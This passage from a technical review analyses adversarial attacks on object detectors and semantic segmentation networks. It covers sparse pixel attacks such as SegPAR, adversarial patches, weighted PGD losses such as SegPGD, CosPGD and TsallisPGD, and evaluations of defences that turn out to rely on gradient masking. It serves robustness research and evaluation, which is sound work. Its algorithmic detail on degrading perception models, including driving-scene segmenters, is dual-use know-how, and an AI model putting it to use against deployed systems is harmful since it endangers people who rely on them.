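An earlier black-box attack, GARSDC, lowered YOLO's mAP by the same 29 points but needed more than twice as many queries. The size of the perturbation is less certain. Song, Ko and Jung say that the attack changes 0.02% of the area of COCO images, but the figure of 2,043 would mean about 680 pixels, or 0.22% of a 640 × 480 image, if it counts colour values, and 0.67% if it counts pixels.

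Other sparse attacks on detectors also change hundreds of pixels. *RPATTACK* (2021) reports hiding every object from YOLO v4 and Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC by changing 0.32% of the pixels on average, about 600 in a 500 × 375 photograph. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) first looks for a minimal set of pixels sufficient for a detection, then attacks only those. It reports that this makes the perturbations of existing black-box attacks smaller and harder to see.

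### SegPAR: one class at a time

Song, Go and colleagues (2026), in *SegPAR*, adapted RFPAR to segmentation. Their attacker sees only the predicted label map, without any scores. In this setting, RFPAR tends to spend its queries on a few large or easily altered regions and neglect the rest of the image. SegPAR instead searches each class separately:

1. Query the original image and make a mask for each class in the predicted map. These masks stay fixed.
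2. Crop the image to the smallest box around each mask and give the crop to the agent.
3. The agent assigns a probability to every position in the crop, with zero outside the mask. The attack draws the pixels to change from these probabilities and sets each colour channel to 0 or 255.
4. Query the network with the changed image and compute a separate reward from the labels inside each mask.
5. Keep the best changes. When the rewards stop improving, reset the agent and continue from the changed image.

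Restricting each search to a mask helps because the box around a thin or irregular object contains many pixels of other classes. Searching by class also suits mIoU, which gives the traffic sign class the same weight as the road class. When both attacks used the same reward, SegPAR damaged the labels of traffic signs, traffic lights, people and riders much earlier than RFPAR did, with sharp drops within about 200 queries.

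The second change concerns the reward. An obvious choice is the number of labels that changed since the previous step. This works for the first step but misleads the agent later, when many labels are already wrong. Suppose the attack has to choose between two candidates:

| Change since the previous step | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Original label becomes wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong label returns to the original | 0 | 60 |
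| Wrong label becomes a different wrong label | 0 | 40 |

Counting changes gives A a reward of 50 and B a reward of 120, although B leaves 40 fewer wrong labels than before. SegPAR's discrepancy reward compares every label with the original prediction instead. It adds one for each newly wrong label, subtracts one for each that returns, and ignores moves between wrong labels. A now gets 50 and B gets −40. (The actual rewards also divide by the number of changed pixels and a constant.)

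Song, Go and colleagues tested the attack on 100 validation images each from Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC 2012 and ADE20K, which has 150 classes. Each attack could use up to 1,000 queries, with a target of changing about 5% of the pixels. PointWise and SparseEvo, two of the competing attacks, start from an image that already fools the model and remove unnecessary changes. The table gives the remaining mIoU on Cityscapes, with the share of pixels changed in brackets.

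| Network | No attack | PointWise | SparseEvo | RFPAR | SegPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | 79.8% | 43.3% (5.7%) | 22.8% (5.4%) | 17.6% (4.5%) | 10.1% (3.3%) |
| PSPNet | 79.3% | 39.1% (5.8%) | 24.6% (4.5%) | 15.3% (4.6%) | 5.7% (3.5%) |
| SegFormer | 80.2% | 59.4% (10.5%) | 60.2% (5.3%) | 56.6% (4.5%) | 34.1% (4.0%) |
| SETR | 78.0% | 60.7% (9.1%) | 60.2% (5.7%) | 52.7% (4.5%) | 48.1% (3.9%) |

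SegPAR lowered scores the most while changing the fewest pixels on every network. On PASCAL VOC, it lowered DeepLabV3's score from 86.1% to 23.8% by changing 2.24% of the pixels, with 680 queries on average. The two transformers, SegFormer and SETR, were the most robust.

These attacks are sparse only in comparison with dense ones. At the full Cityscapes resolution of 2048 × 1024, 3.5% of the image is about 74,000 pixels. Changing that many pixels to extreme colours could damage a segmentation even if their positions were random, and the main comparison has no random-position control. It therefore shows that SegPAR's search is better than its competitors', but not how much of the damage depends on which pixels are changed.

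The new reward and the search by class contribute differently on the two datasets. On PASCAL VOC, giving RFPAR the discrepancy reward lowered DeepLabV3's mIoU under attack from 46.6% to 27.7%, most of the drop to SegPAR's 23.8%. On Cityscapes, the same reward weakened RFPAR, leaving mIoU at 21.0% instead of 17.6%, although the attack also changed fewer pixels. Song, Go and colleagues suggest that in a large image the agent too rarely finds a change that earns a positive reward. Searching by class makes each search area smaller, and the discrepancy reward then works on Cityscapes too.

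SegPAR was also more effective than PGD₀ in many tests and came close to sparse-PGD, although both of those attacks have access to the gradients. This is probably because the experiment ran them weakly. Each had 200 gradient updates for a given pixel budget, compared with 10,000 steps in the classifier tests of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, and both used the ordinary cross-entropy loss. SegPAR could use up to 1,000 queries to reach its final budget. Song, Go and colleagues themselves call for stronger white-box attacks designed for segmentation.

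### Scattered pixels and patches

A patch is also sparse, since it leaves most of the image unchanged, but its pixels are all in one place. A patch of 200 × 200 pixels covers 1.9% of a full Cityscapes image. With windows of 101 × 101 pixels, the receptive-field bound limits its effect to the labels under it and within 50 pixels of its edge. These form a 300 × 300 square of 90,000 labels, about 4.3% of the map. If an attacker spreads the same 40,000 pixels evenly over the image, every label away from the border has about 195 of them in its window.

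Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues tested patches of this size in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. They trained one patch for each of seven networks on the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, randomly rescaling, cropping and flipping the scenes. They pasted each patch into the centre of the validation images. They used a patch of random noise as a control to separate the effect of the trained pattern from the effect of covering part of the scene.

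| Network | mIoU with random patch | mIoU with the network's own patch |
|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 90.0% | 79.1% |
| PIDNet-M | 86.2% | 73.2% |
| PIDNet-S | 86.5% | 77.9% |
| ICNet | 65.6% | 62.0% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.4% | 29.9% |
| SegFormer | 81.2% | 44.9% |

BiSeNetV2 doesn't fit well with Shekhar and colleagues' division between local damage in convolutional networks and far-reaching damage in transformers. It is convolutional, yet it lost more than 38 points, the largest drop. The patches hardly transferred, even within the PIDNet family. No network lost more than 0.25 points to a patch made for another.

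Nakka and Salzmann also found that the effect of their universal patches varied widely between networks. They placed a perturbed rectangle at the centre of each of 400 test images and measured the share of all labels that changed.

| Patch area | FCN | DRN | DANet | PSPNet | PSANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 37% |
| 2.3% | 4% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| 4.0% | 9% | 14% | 15% | 27% | 70% |
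| 9.0% | 18% | 28% | 42% | 83% | 90% |

PSPNet withstood the smallest patch and failed almost completely under the largest, as one might expect if pooling dilutes a change that covers too little of the image. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) reports that Nesti and colleagues had less success with patches, finding segmentation networks harder to corrupt this way than classifiers or detectors.

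SegPAR's scattered pixels reduced SegFormer's mIoU to 34.1% by changing 4.0% of each image, and the patch reduced it to 44.9% by changing 1.9%. The same patch had to work on every image but could be optimised with gradients, whereas SegPAR adapted to each image and used only the predicted labels. The results therefore don't show which shape is better, but they do show that a patch can greatly reduce the accuracy of a network with attention. For a network with small receptive fields, the bound favours scattered pixels.

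An attacker can print a patch and put it into the scene, but changing scattered pixels requires control of the digital image. RFPAR, the attack by Song, Ko and Jung, chooses new pixel positions for each image. They compare it to defective pixels in a camera sensor, but those stay in the same place in every picture, so RFPAR's success rate is little evidence of how ordinary sensor faults would affect a model.

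### Success when only part of the map changes

PointWise and SparseEvo need a yes-or-no definition of success before removing pixels. Song, Go and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the share of changed labels reached a threshold, and they tried several thresholds to find the one that brought the share of changed pixels closest to 5%. The number of pixels such an attack must change therefore depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, an attack that erases every pedestrian would also count as a failure, while one that turns a large sky into building would count as a success.

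The location of the changed labels matters as much as their number. If a patch covers 1% of the image and 2% of the labels change, as with the FCN, up to half of the changed labels may lie under the patch. With PSANet, 37% of the labels changed, so at least 36% of the map was wrong outside the patch. Reporting the labels outside the perturbed area separately would make results for patches and scattered pixels easier to compare. Reports of an indirect attack on a particular object need two figures, one for the labels the attacker meant to change and one for those the attacker meant to preserve.

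Detection has a similar problem with thresholds. On a driving video from the Argoverse collection, RFPAR removed 94% of the detected objects, but mAP fell by only 5 points. Song, Ko and Jung attribute this to classes with many objects, where losing some has little effect on the score. That is hard to reconcile with a 94% loss, because every missed object lowers average precision. The confidence threshold is a more likely reason. If an attack lowers every confidence from 0.8 to 0.4, all the objects count as removed, but their boxes keep the same ranking. An evaluator that includes low-confidence boxes would then report the same mAP, while a car that ignores boxes below 0.5 would detect none of the objects.

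## Scoring a segmentation attack and weighting its pixels

An attack that changes only part of a label map can look strong or weak depending on the score. In the earlier scene of 900 road and 100 pedestrian pixels, labelling all the pedestrian pixels as road hides every pedestrian and cuts mIoU to 45%, but pixel accuracy is still 90%. Relabelling 100 road pixels as pedestrian hides no pedestrians and gives the same pixel accuracy, but mIoU falls only to 69%, because the IoU is 800/900 for road and 100/200 for pedestrian.

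The score also determines which pixels an attacker should target. Every flipped label lowers pixel accuracy by the same amount, but flipping a label in a rare class usually lowers mIoU more than flipping one in a common class. The main white-box attacks since 2022 differ mostly in how they weight the pixels, and no weighting has worked best for every network, perturbation size and score.

### One score for many images

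An evaluator can compute mIoU for each image and average the results, or compute it once from the pixel counts of the whole dataset. Suppose the dataset has a second image with 500 road and 500 pedestrian pixels, all labelled correctly. After the attack hides the pedestrians in the first image, the two images score 45% and 100%, which average to 72.5%. The mIoU from the combined pixel counts is 88.3%, because the hidden pixels are only a sixth of all pedestrian pixels.

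Benchmarks typically use the dataset score, and an attacker can't maximise the damage to it one image at a time. The IoU of class c is

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

where TP_c counts the pixels of class c that the network labels correctly, FP_c the pixels of other classes that it labels as c, and FN_c the pixels of class c that it labels as something else. All three counts run over every image, so the damage from one flipped label depends on what happens in the others.

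Suppose the attacker can either turn the 100 pedestrian pixels in the first image into road or turn 200 of its road pixels into pedestrian. The table gives the dataset's mIoU after each attack.

| State of the second image | 100 pedestrian pixels become road | 200 road pixels become pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| All labels correct | 88.3% | 80.4% |
| All pedestrian pixels already labelled road | 35.0% | 37.8% |

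The best attack on one image depends on the attack on the other. Adding false pedestrians does more damage than hiding the real ones if the other image is intact, but hiding them does more if the other image has already lost its pedestrians.

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, avoid this problem by attacking an upper bound on mIoU. Dropping FP_c from the denominator can only make the fraction larger, so

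$$\text{mIoU} \le \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{TP_c}{N_c}$$

where N_c is the number of pixels that truly belong to class c. The right-hand side is the accuracy within each class, averaged over the classes. It is a plain sum over pixels, in which every correct pixel of class c adds 1/(C·N_c), so an attacker can lower it one image at a time. Croce and colleagues take N_c from the training images so that the attack uses no information about the test set.

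The bound can mislead the attacker because it does not count false detections. With the second image intact, the bound falls to 91.7% when the pedestrian pixels become road and to 92.9% when road pixels become pedestrian. An attacker minimizing the bound would therefore hide the pedestrians, although adding false pedestrians lowers the true mIoU further.

The class weights often help. Croce and colleagues ran 300-step attacks on an adversarially trained UPerNet, a convolutional segmentation network, using PASCAL VOC images and changes of up to 12/255. Adding the weights raised pixel accuracy after the attack from 31.5% to 36.9% but lowered mIoU from 10.3% to 6.7%, so the weighted attack was stronger only when measured by mIoU. At 4/255, the weighted attack was weaker on both scores.

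### Where cross-entropy spends its effort

The standard untargeted attack increases the sum of the pixels' cross-entropy losses. Each pixel's loss is −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of its true class, and the gradient of this loss with respect to the true class's logit has magnitude 1 − p. The perturbation is therefore driven mostly by pixels that are already misclassified and need no further change. A misclassified pixel with p = 0.01 has a gradient of magnitude 0.99, while a pixel that is still confidently correct, with p = 0.99, has a gradient of magnitude 0.01.

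The total loss is just as misleading. Lowering the true-class probability of an already misclassified pixel from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the loss without changing any label. With two classes, a drop from 0.6 to 0.4 flips a pixel's label but adds only 0.4 to the loss.

The 0.75 confidence rule of Metzen and colleagues addresses a milder form of this problem in targeted attacks, where finished pixels outweigh unfinished ones only because there are more of them. In an untargeted attack, each finished pixel usually also contributes a larger gradient than an unfinished one.

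An image classifier doesn't have this problem because it has only one output. The factor 1 − p scales the whole gradient, and projected gradient descent discards that scale when it takes the sign. In segmentation, the attack sums the gradients of all the pixels before taking the sign, so pixels with larger gradients have more influence on the sign.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, tracked correctly and wrongly labelled pixels during attacks and found that the wrongly labelled ones dominated the total loss. Giving each pixel a weight corrects this imbalance at the network's output, but doesn't account for how easily a change to the image can move each pixel's scores.

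### SegPGD: shifting weight between right and wrong pixels

SegPGD splits the pixels into those that the network currently labels correctly, P_T, and those that it labels wrongly, P_F. With J_n for the cross-entropy loss at pixel n and N for the number of pixels, its loss is

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{n \in P_T} J_n + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{n \in P_F} J_n, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

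where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. In a run of 100 steps, wrong pixels have no weight at step 1. At step 51, λ is 0.25 and a correct pixel weighs three times as much as a wrong one. By the last step the weights are almost equal, and the loss is practically ordinary cross-entropy again (halved, which makes no difference to the sign).

Gu and colleagues gradually restore weight to misclassified pixels because pixels the attack ignores can become correct again. Keeping λ at zero throughout amounts to using the active set of Xie and colleagues, which drops a pixel as soon as it is misclassified. In tests on PASCAL VOC, the gradual schedule beat both λ = 0 and fixed values such as 0.1 or 0.3. Logarithmic and exponential schedules worked about as well as the linear one, so the schedule's exact shape seems to matter little.

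A one-step attack can ignore pixels that the model already misclassifies, because there are no later steps in which they could revert to the correct class. On a PSPNet with ordinary training, ignoring these pixels in the fast gradient sign method lowered mIoU under attack on PASCAL VOC from 36.76% to 30.80%. On an adversarially trained PSPNet, it changed mIoU by just over one point.

### CosPGD: weighting by similarity to the label

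SegPGD's weight jumps when a label flips. Early in the attack, a pixel just on the correct side of the boundary has nearly full weight, and a pixel just on the wrong side has almost none. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replace the jump with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the true label. Written as a vector, the label has a 1 for the true class y and 0 for every other class, so the weight simplifies to

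$$w = \frac{p_y}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}}$$

The weight is close to 1 for a confidently correct pixel and close to 0 for a confidently misclassified one, and it needs no schedule. With this weight, the gradient's signs changed less often between steps on DeepLabV3 than under SegPGD or ordinary projected gradient descent. The weight also works for tasks without right and wrong labels, such as estimating how far each pixel has moved between two video frames.

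In their formula, Agnihotri and colleagues write the gradient in front of the product of weight and loss, which taken literally means differentiating the weight too. With two classes, that product peaks at about p = 0.42 and falls towards zero as p decreases from there. An attack that followed the product's exact gradient would therefore push badly misclassified pixels back towards the decision boundary. Treating the weight as a constant at each step avoids this.

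### TsallisPGD: changing the loss itself

In May 2026, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, replaced cross-entropy with a family of losses that has one adjustable parameter, q:

$$L_q(p) = \frac{1 - p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

As q approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For any q below 1, the loss can't exceed 1/(1 − q), so the attack gains almost nothing by pushing an already misclassified pixel further. With q = 0, the loss is 1 − p, the total probability of the wrong classes.

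Differentiating with respect to p gives −p^(−q), which is the cross-entropy slope −1/p multiplied by p^(1−q). The new loss therefore weights each pixel by p^(1−q), and the slope on the true class's logit has size

$$p^{\,1-q}\,(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative of this expression to zero shows that the pull is strongest at

$$p^{*} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

The peak is at p = 0.75 for q = −2 and at p = 0.5 for q = 0, and it moves to 0 as q approaches 1. Thus q sets the confidence level at which the attack gives pixels the most weight.

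Matyasko and colleagues raise q linearly from −2 to 1 during the attack. They chose this schedule after trying six linear ones on separate validation images. Like SegPGD, the attack starts with the pixels that are still classified correctly and ends with ordinary cross-entropy.

### The weights on three pixels

The table compares three pixels in a two-class network, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class. Pixel A is confidently correct (p = 0.99), pixel B is narrowly correct (p = 0.60), and pixel C is misclassified (p = 0.01). The table multiplies each weight by the pixel's cross-entropy slope, 1 − p, and gives the result as a share of the total. Only the shares matter, because the sign step discards the overall scale.

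| Loss | A (p = 0.99) | B (p = 0.60) | C (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.7% | 28.6% | 70.7% |
| SegPGD, first step | 2.4% | 97.6% | 0% |
| SegPGD, halfway | 1.4% | 54.1% | 44.6% |
| CosPGD | 2.8% | 94.3% | 2.8% |
| TsallisPGD, first step (q = −2) | 10.1% | 89.9% | 0.001% |
| TsallisPGD, halfway (q = −0.5) | 5.0% | 94.5% | 0.5% |

Under CosPGD, pixel B's weight is 0.60/√(0.60² + 0.40²) = 0.83. Multiplying this by the slope of 0.40 gives 0.33. Pixels A and C come to 0.01 each.

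All three methods shift weight away from the lost pixel, but they give nearly all of it to pixel B, the narrowly correct one. The confidently correct pixel never gets more than about a tenth. Matyasko and colleagues describe low values of q as a way to focus on high-confidence pixels, but moving the peak weight to p = 0.99 would take q = −98. Focusing on pixel B is still sensible because it needs the smallest change to become misclassified, and some confident pixels will probably lose confidence as the attack proceeds.

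The methods differ more later in the run. By the halfway point, SegPGD already gives the lost pixel 45% of the pull, while TsallisPGD still gives it almost none.

### What SegPGD and CosPGD gain

Gu and colleagues compare the attacks mainly by mIoU, but they also plot the share of mislabelled pixels, which was higher under SegPGD than under projected gradient descent (PGD) after the same number of steps. For the mIoU tests, they allowed changes of up to 8/255 and ran 100 steps against adversarially trained versions of PSPNet on PASCAL VOC. On a network trained against three-step PGD, PGD reduced mIoU to 13.89% and SegPGD reduced it to 9.67%. On one trained against seven-step PGD, the figures were 16.97% and 16.20%. The benefit of SegPGD's pixel weighting can therefore shrink from about four points to less than one when only the network's training changes.

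Agnihotri and colleagues attacked a normally trained SegFormer on ADE20K. The table shows what they call mean pixel accuracy, then mIoU, for changes of up to 2/255.

| Steps | Projected gradient descent | SegPGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.4% / 8.5% | 10.2% / 5.8% | 10.1% / 5.4% |
| 10 | 9.5% / 5.4% | 6.6% / 3.7% | 4.3% / 2.2% |
| 100 | 6.1% / 3.3% | 4.0% / 2.2% | 2.5% / 1.4% |

CosPGD achieves in ten steps what SegPGD achieves in about a hundred. At a perturbation size of 8/255, ten steps of any of the three attacks bring mIoU below 1%, so it is hard to tell at that size which attack is better.

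The methods differ more clearly on an adversarially trained network. Agnihotri and colleagues also attacked the robust UPerNet released by Croce and colleagues, using PASCAL VOC and 300 steps. They tested two versions of CosPGD, one that applies softmax to the logits before computing the cosine similarity and one that applies the sigmoid. The table gives accuracy, then mIoU.

| Largest change | CosPGD, softmax | CosPGD, sigmoid | SegPGD |
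|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.5% / 64.1% | 88.6% / 64.4% | 88.4% / 63.8% |
| 8/255 | 72.8% / 39.5% | 76.0% / 44.1% | 72.9% / 38.7% |
| 12/255 | 34.6% / 12.7% | 47.4% / 21.1% | 35.9% / 11.3% |
| 16/255 | 8.8% / 2.9% | 22.6% / 10.2% | 12.2% / 3.4% |

SegPGD is slightly stronger at 4/255, and the softmax version of CosPGD is stronger at 16/255. Between those budgets, CosPGD reduces accuracy more and SegPGD reduces mIoU more. CosPGD has a clearer advantage in short runs. After 30 steps at 12/255, it reduced accuracy to 42.1% and mIoU to 14.8%, compared with 48.3% and 16.1% for SegPGD.

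The sigmoid does badly because it converts each logit without comparing it with those of the other classes. Suppose the true class has a logit of 5 and a wrong class has 9. The softmax gives the true class a probability of 0.018, so the pixel's weight is also 0.018. The sigmoid turns both logits into values above 0.99, and the weight is 0.70. Multiplying that weight by the slope of 0.98 gives a pull of 0.69, so the pull of this lost pixel is about twice that of a pixel on the boundary between two classes.

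This detail changes how CosPGD ranks. No code was available, so Croce and colleagues wrote their own version, using the sigmoid. They also ran CosPGD and SegPGD with plain projected gradient descent, but ran their own losses with APGD, which adapts its step size, and with a perturbation limit that starts above the permitted size and shrinks to it. In their test on the robust UPerNet at 12/255, accuracy was 56.6% under CosPGD and 45.3% under SegPGD.

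With APGD, the same sigmoid version of CosPGD leaves 47.4%, the softmax version leaves 34.6%, and SegPGD leaves 35.9%. On this network, the choice of optimiser changed the result by about nine points for either attack, far more than the choice between SegPGD's and CosPGD's weights did.

### Six losses with the same optimiser

Matyasko and colleagues make a fairer comparison by running six losses with the same optimiser (APGD), shrinking limit and 300 steps. The six are cross-entropy, the losses from the three weighted attacks, and two losses from Croce and colleagues. Of those last two, masked cross-entropy gives misclassified pixels no weight at any step. The other, the Jensen–Shannon loss, measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label, and its slope approaches zero as p does. Its shares for pixels A, B and C would be about 2%, 82% and 16%.

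The test covers seven trained networks at three perturbation sizes each, for 21 settings in total. The table gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU, for five of the settings. "Robust" marks adversarially trained networks. The last row gives each attack's average rank over all 21 settings, where 1 is the strongest.

| Network, dataset and largest change | TsallisPGD | Masked | CosPGD | Jensen–Shannon | SegPGD | Cross-entropy |
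|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes, 0.25/255 | 7.2 / 5.6 | 6.5 / 5.0 | 7.9 / 5.8 | 9.0 / 6.5 | 14.1 / 9.2 | 22.1 / 12.9 |
| Robust PSPNet, Cityscapes, 1/255 | 4.1 / 2.1 | 2.7 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 1.5 | 3.8 / 1.8 | 12.4 / 5.8 | 16.2 / 6.4 |
| Robust UPerNet, PASCAL VOC, 4/255 | 88.7 / 64.7 | 89.2 / 65.8 | 88.8 / 65.0 | 88.7 / 64.8 | 88.7 / 64.7 | 89.0 / 65.5 |
| Robust UPerNet, PASCAL VOC, 12/255 | 30.7 / 9.7 | 31.5 / 10.1 | 34.6 / 12.6 | 38.4 / 15.2 | 35.9 / 11.6 | 53.1 / 23.2 |
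| Robust Segmenter, ADE20K, 8/255 | 34.0 / 7.6 | 36.0 / 8.5 | 34.0 / 7.6 | 34.4 / 7.7 | 34.3 / 7.5 | 39.8 / 9.4 |
| Average rank, 21 settings | 1.38 / 1.57 | 2.43 / 2.76 | 2.81 / 2.57 | 3.71 / 3.86 | 4.05 / 3.52 | 5.95 / 5.86 |

TsallisPGD has the best average rank on both scores. Counting ties, it leaves the lowest pixel accuracy in 16 settings and the lowest mIoU in 13. But when it beats every other attack, it leads the runner-up by at most 0.8 points of accuracy and 0.4 points of mIoU, and it trails by up to 1.4 and 0.7 points when it loses. Most of the gain comes from dropping plain cross-entropy, which left accuracy more than 20 points higher on the robust UPerNet at 12/255.

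The score changes the ranking here too. Masked cross-entropy comes second on pixel accuracy, but CosPGD comes second on mIoU.

Masked cross-entropy is the λ = 0 rule that Gu and colleagues rejected, so it is surprising that it now beats their schedule on average. The optimiser may be the reason, since APGD shortens its steps when progress stalls, which should make neglected pixels less likely to flip back and forth. But masking is still weaker than plain cross-entropy in some settings, such as on the robust UPerNet at 4/255.

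Croce and colleagues conjecture that the explanation is perturbation size. A large perturbation pushes misclassified pixels far past the decision boundary, where they rarely revert, so the attack can safely ignore them. A small one leaves many pixels near the boundary, so the attack has to keep working on pixels on both sides. The UPerNet results fit this explanation, since masking is the weakest of the six losses at 4/255 and the second strongest at 12/255. Counting how many pixels revert at each perturbation size would test it.

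Matyasko and colleagues found a similar pattern when they held q fixed. On the robust UPerNet, the best q was 0.5 at 4/255, 0 at 8/255 and −1 at 12/255, so the best attack put more weight on confident pixels as the perturbation grew. The pattern did not hold on a robust PSPNet for Cityscapes. At 0.25/255, q = −2 gave the lowest accuracy and q = 0 the lowest mIoU, so the best q depended on the score even for the same network and perturbation size.

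Different values of q also succeed in different places. On the UPerNet at 12/255, the best fixed value left an accuracy of 31.5% and an mIoU of 10.2%, but keeping the most damaging result from several values left 27.2% and 7.3%. The moving schedule left 30.7% and 9.7%, so it recovers only a small part of that difference in a single run. The two tests probably used different images, but the scores for plain cross-entropy differ by less than a point between them. An evaluator who has the compute for several runs therefore learns more from an ensemble of attacks than from any one weighting.

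## How stronger tests changed claims of robust segmentation

With enough steps, almost any of the weighted attacks ruins the output of an ordinary segmentation network. The choice of attack matters more for networks claimed to be robust. Matyasko and colleagues blame weak early attacks for the mistaken belief that segmentation networks are inherently harder to fool than classifiers. Several defended networks also looked robust under short attacks but lost almost all their accuracy when other researchers ran longer ones.

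### Eight architectures and a ten-step attack

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) compared eight network designs, none adversarially trained, on 346 images from PASCAL VOC and 500 from Cityscapes. The main score was the IoU ratio, the IoU under attack divided by the IoU without one. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method and an iterated version that changes each colour value by one level per step. With a limit of 8 levels, the iterated attack ran for 10 steps, so it had at most two steps left after reaching the limit.

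Under attack, networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept more of their IoU than the older chain-like networks built on VGG. Larger networks were not much more robust than smaller ones. E-Net, with 1.5 MB of parameters, was often about as robust as Dilated-Net, with 512.6 MB.

The most robust design was a version of DeepLab v2 that processes the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel. The table shows IoU ratios on PASCAL VOC with perturbations limited to 8 levels. The ten-step attack targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

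| DeepLab v2 | One-step attack | Ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% scale only | 37.3% | 18.0% |
| 75% scale only | 39.7% | 17.9% |
| 100% scale only | 37.7% | 15.5% |
| All three scales | 53.1% | 21.5% |

A ten-step perturbation made at half size did no damage at full size, probably because convolutional networks respond differently to a pattern when its size changes. But an attacker can compute the gradient through all three scales together. Ten steps of this attack cut the multiscale network's lead over the best single scale from 13.4 points to 3.5, and a longer attack might remove it.

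The ranking of architectures therefore rests on weak attacks. On Cityscapes, the one-step attack did more damage than the iterated one at large perturbation limits, which suggests that the iterated attack was working badly. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, later reduced ordinary PSPNet and DeepLabv3 networks to 0.00% pixel accuracy with changes of up to 8/255. These networks can't be ranked at that size, though some architectures may still have an advantage against smaller changes.

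### Two defences that an informed attacker can bypass

Some segmentation networks end with a conditional random field (CRF), which makes nearby or similarly coloured pixels more likely to get the same label. Arnab and colleagues found that a CRF made FCN-8s noticeably more robust to untargeted attacks. Stronger smoothing didn't help, although they had expected smoothing to remove adversarial noise. Robustness was instead correlated with the network's confidence, which averaged 99.1% with the CRF and 95.2% without it.

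High confidence makes the loss and its gradient small, so Arnab and colleagues classify the effect as gradient masking. A smaller gradient alone shouldn't stop an attack that uses only the gradient's sign. But if a pixel's probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the pixel's gradient becomes zero and gives the attack no direction.

Two simple changes to the attacks bypassed the CRF. Perturbations computed on FCN-8s without the CRF damaged the complete network more than perturbations computed on the complete network itself. Attacks aimed at the least likely class worked about equally well with and without the CRF, because the loss for an unlikely class is large and provides a usable gradient.

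Arnab and colleagues then tested random changes to the input, such as blurring or JPEG compression. An attacker who knows about the change can average the gradient over ten random versions of it at each step. JPEG compression has no usable derivative, so when computing the gradient, the attack treats compression as if it left the image unchanged. The table gives the IoU of the multiscale DeepLab v2 on PASCAL VOC, again with a limit of 8 levels.

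| Change to the input | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | – |
| JPEG compression | 47.7% | 19.7% |
| Blur | 43.5% | 18.4% |
| Colour jitter | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Conversion to grey | 25.2% | 13.6% |

Most of the protection disappears once the attacker knows the defence. Keeping the defence secret wouldn't help much. A perturbation designed for colour jitter lowered the JPEG-protected network to 17.2%, below the 19.7% it reached under the attack designed for JPEG. A perturbation designed for JPEG also lowered the unprotected network to 11.6%, so the standard ten-step attack was not the strongest possible.

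These negative findings hold even if the attack was weak, because a better attack could only lower the scores further. A better attack could, however, overturn the claim that one architecture is more robust than another.

### A defence that misled the usual attack

In 2021, Xu, Zhao and Jia published DDC-AT, a form of adversarial training that sends different kinds of pixels through separate branches of the network. Each training batch was half attacked images and half clean ones. The trained networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones and appeared to resist attacks.

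Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked DDC-AT with up to 120 steps. Their strongest attack on it, CIRA+, disturbs the features inside the network as well as the labels. It maximizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} \cos\big(f_b(x+\delta),\, z\big)$$

where J is the cross-entropy loss, f_b gives the features that the network's backbone (its encoder) produces, and z is a vector of random numbers between 0 and 1. The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes for PSPNet with changes of up to 0.03, or about 8/255. The last column takes the most damaging of five attacks for each image.

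| Training | No attack | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | CIRA+, 120 steps | Worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| DDC-AT | 71.7% | 28.7% | 14.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| PGD, half of images attacked | 69.0% | 25.8% | 14.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| PGD, all images attacked | 42.5% | 19.0% | 11.3% | 13.8% | 10.1% |
| CIRA+, all images attacked | 54.9% | 18.4% | 11.0% | 12.3% | 9.6% |

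Extra attack steps alone halved DDC-AT's score. Adding the feature term as well brought it almost to zero, although that term alone left it at 10.9%. The usual gradient therefore missed many successful perturbations, which is evidence of gradient masking. Testing with PGD alone would have ranked DDC-AT above the network trained only on attacked images, even though DDC-AT's worst-case score is about 20 times lower.

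Halmosi and Jelasity justify the random vector z by saying that a random vector in a high-dimensional space has little similarity to any other. That isn't true of vectors with only positive entries. For example, two long vectors of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The attack may instead work by making the features more uniform, which would erase the pattern that identifies each object.

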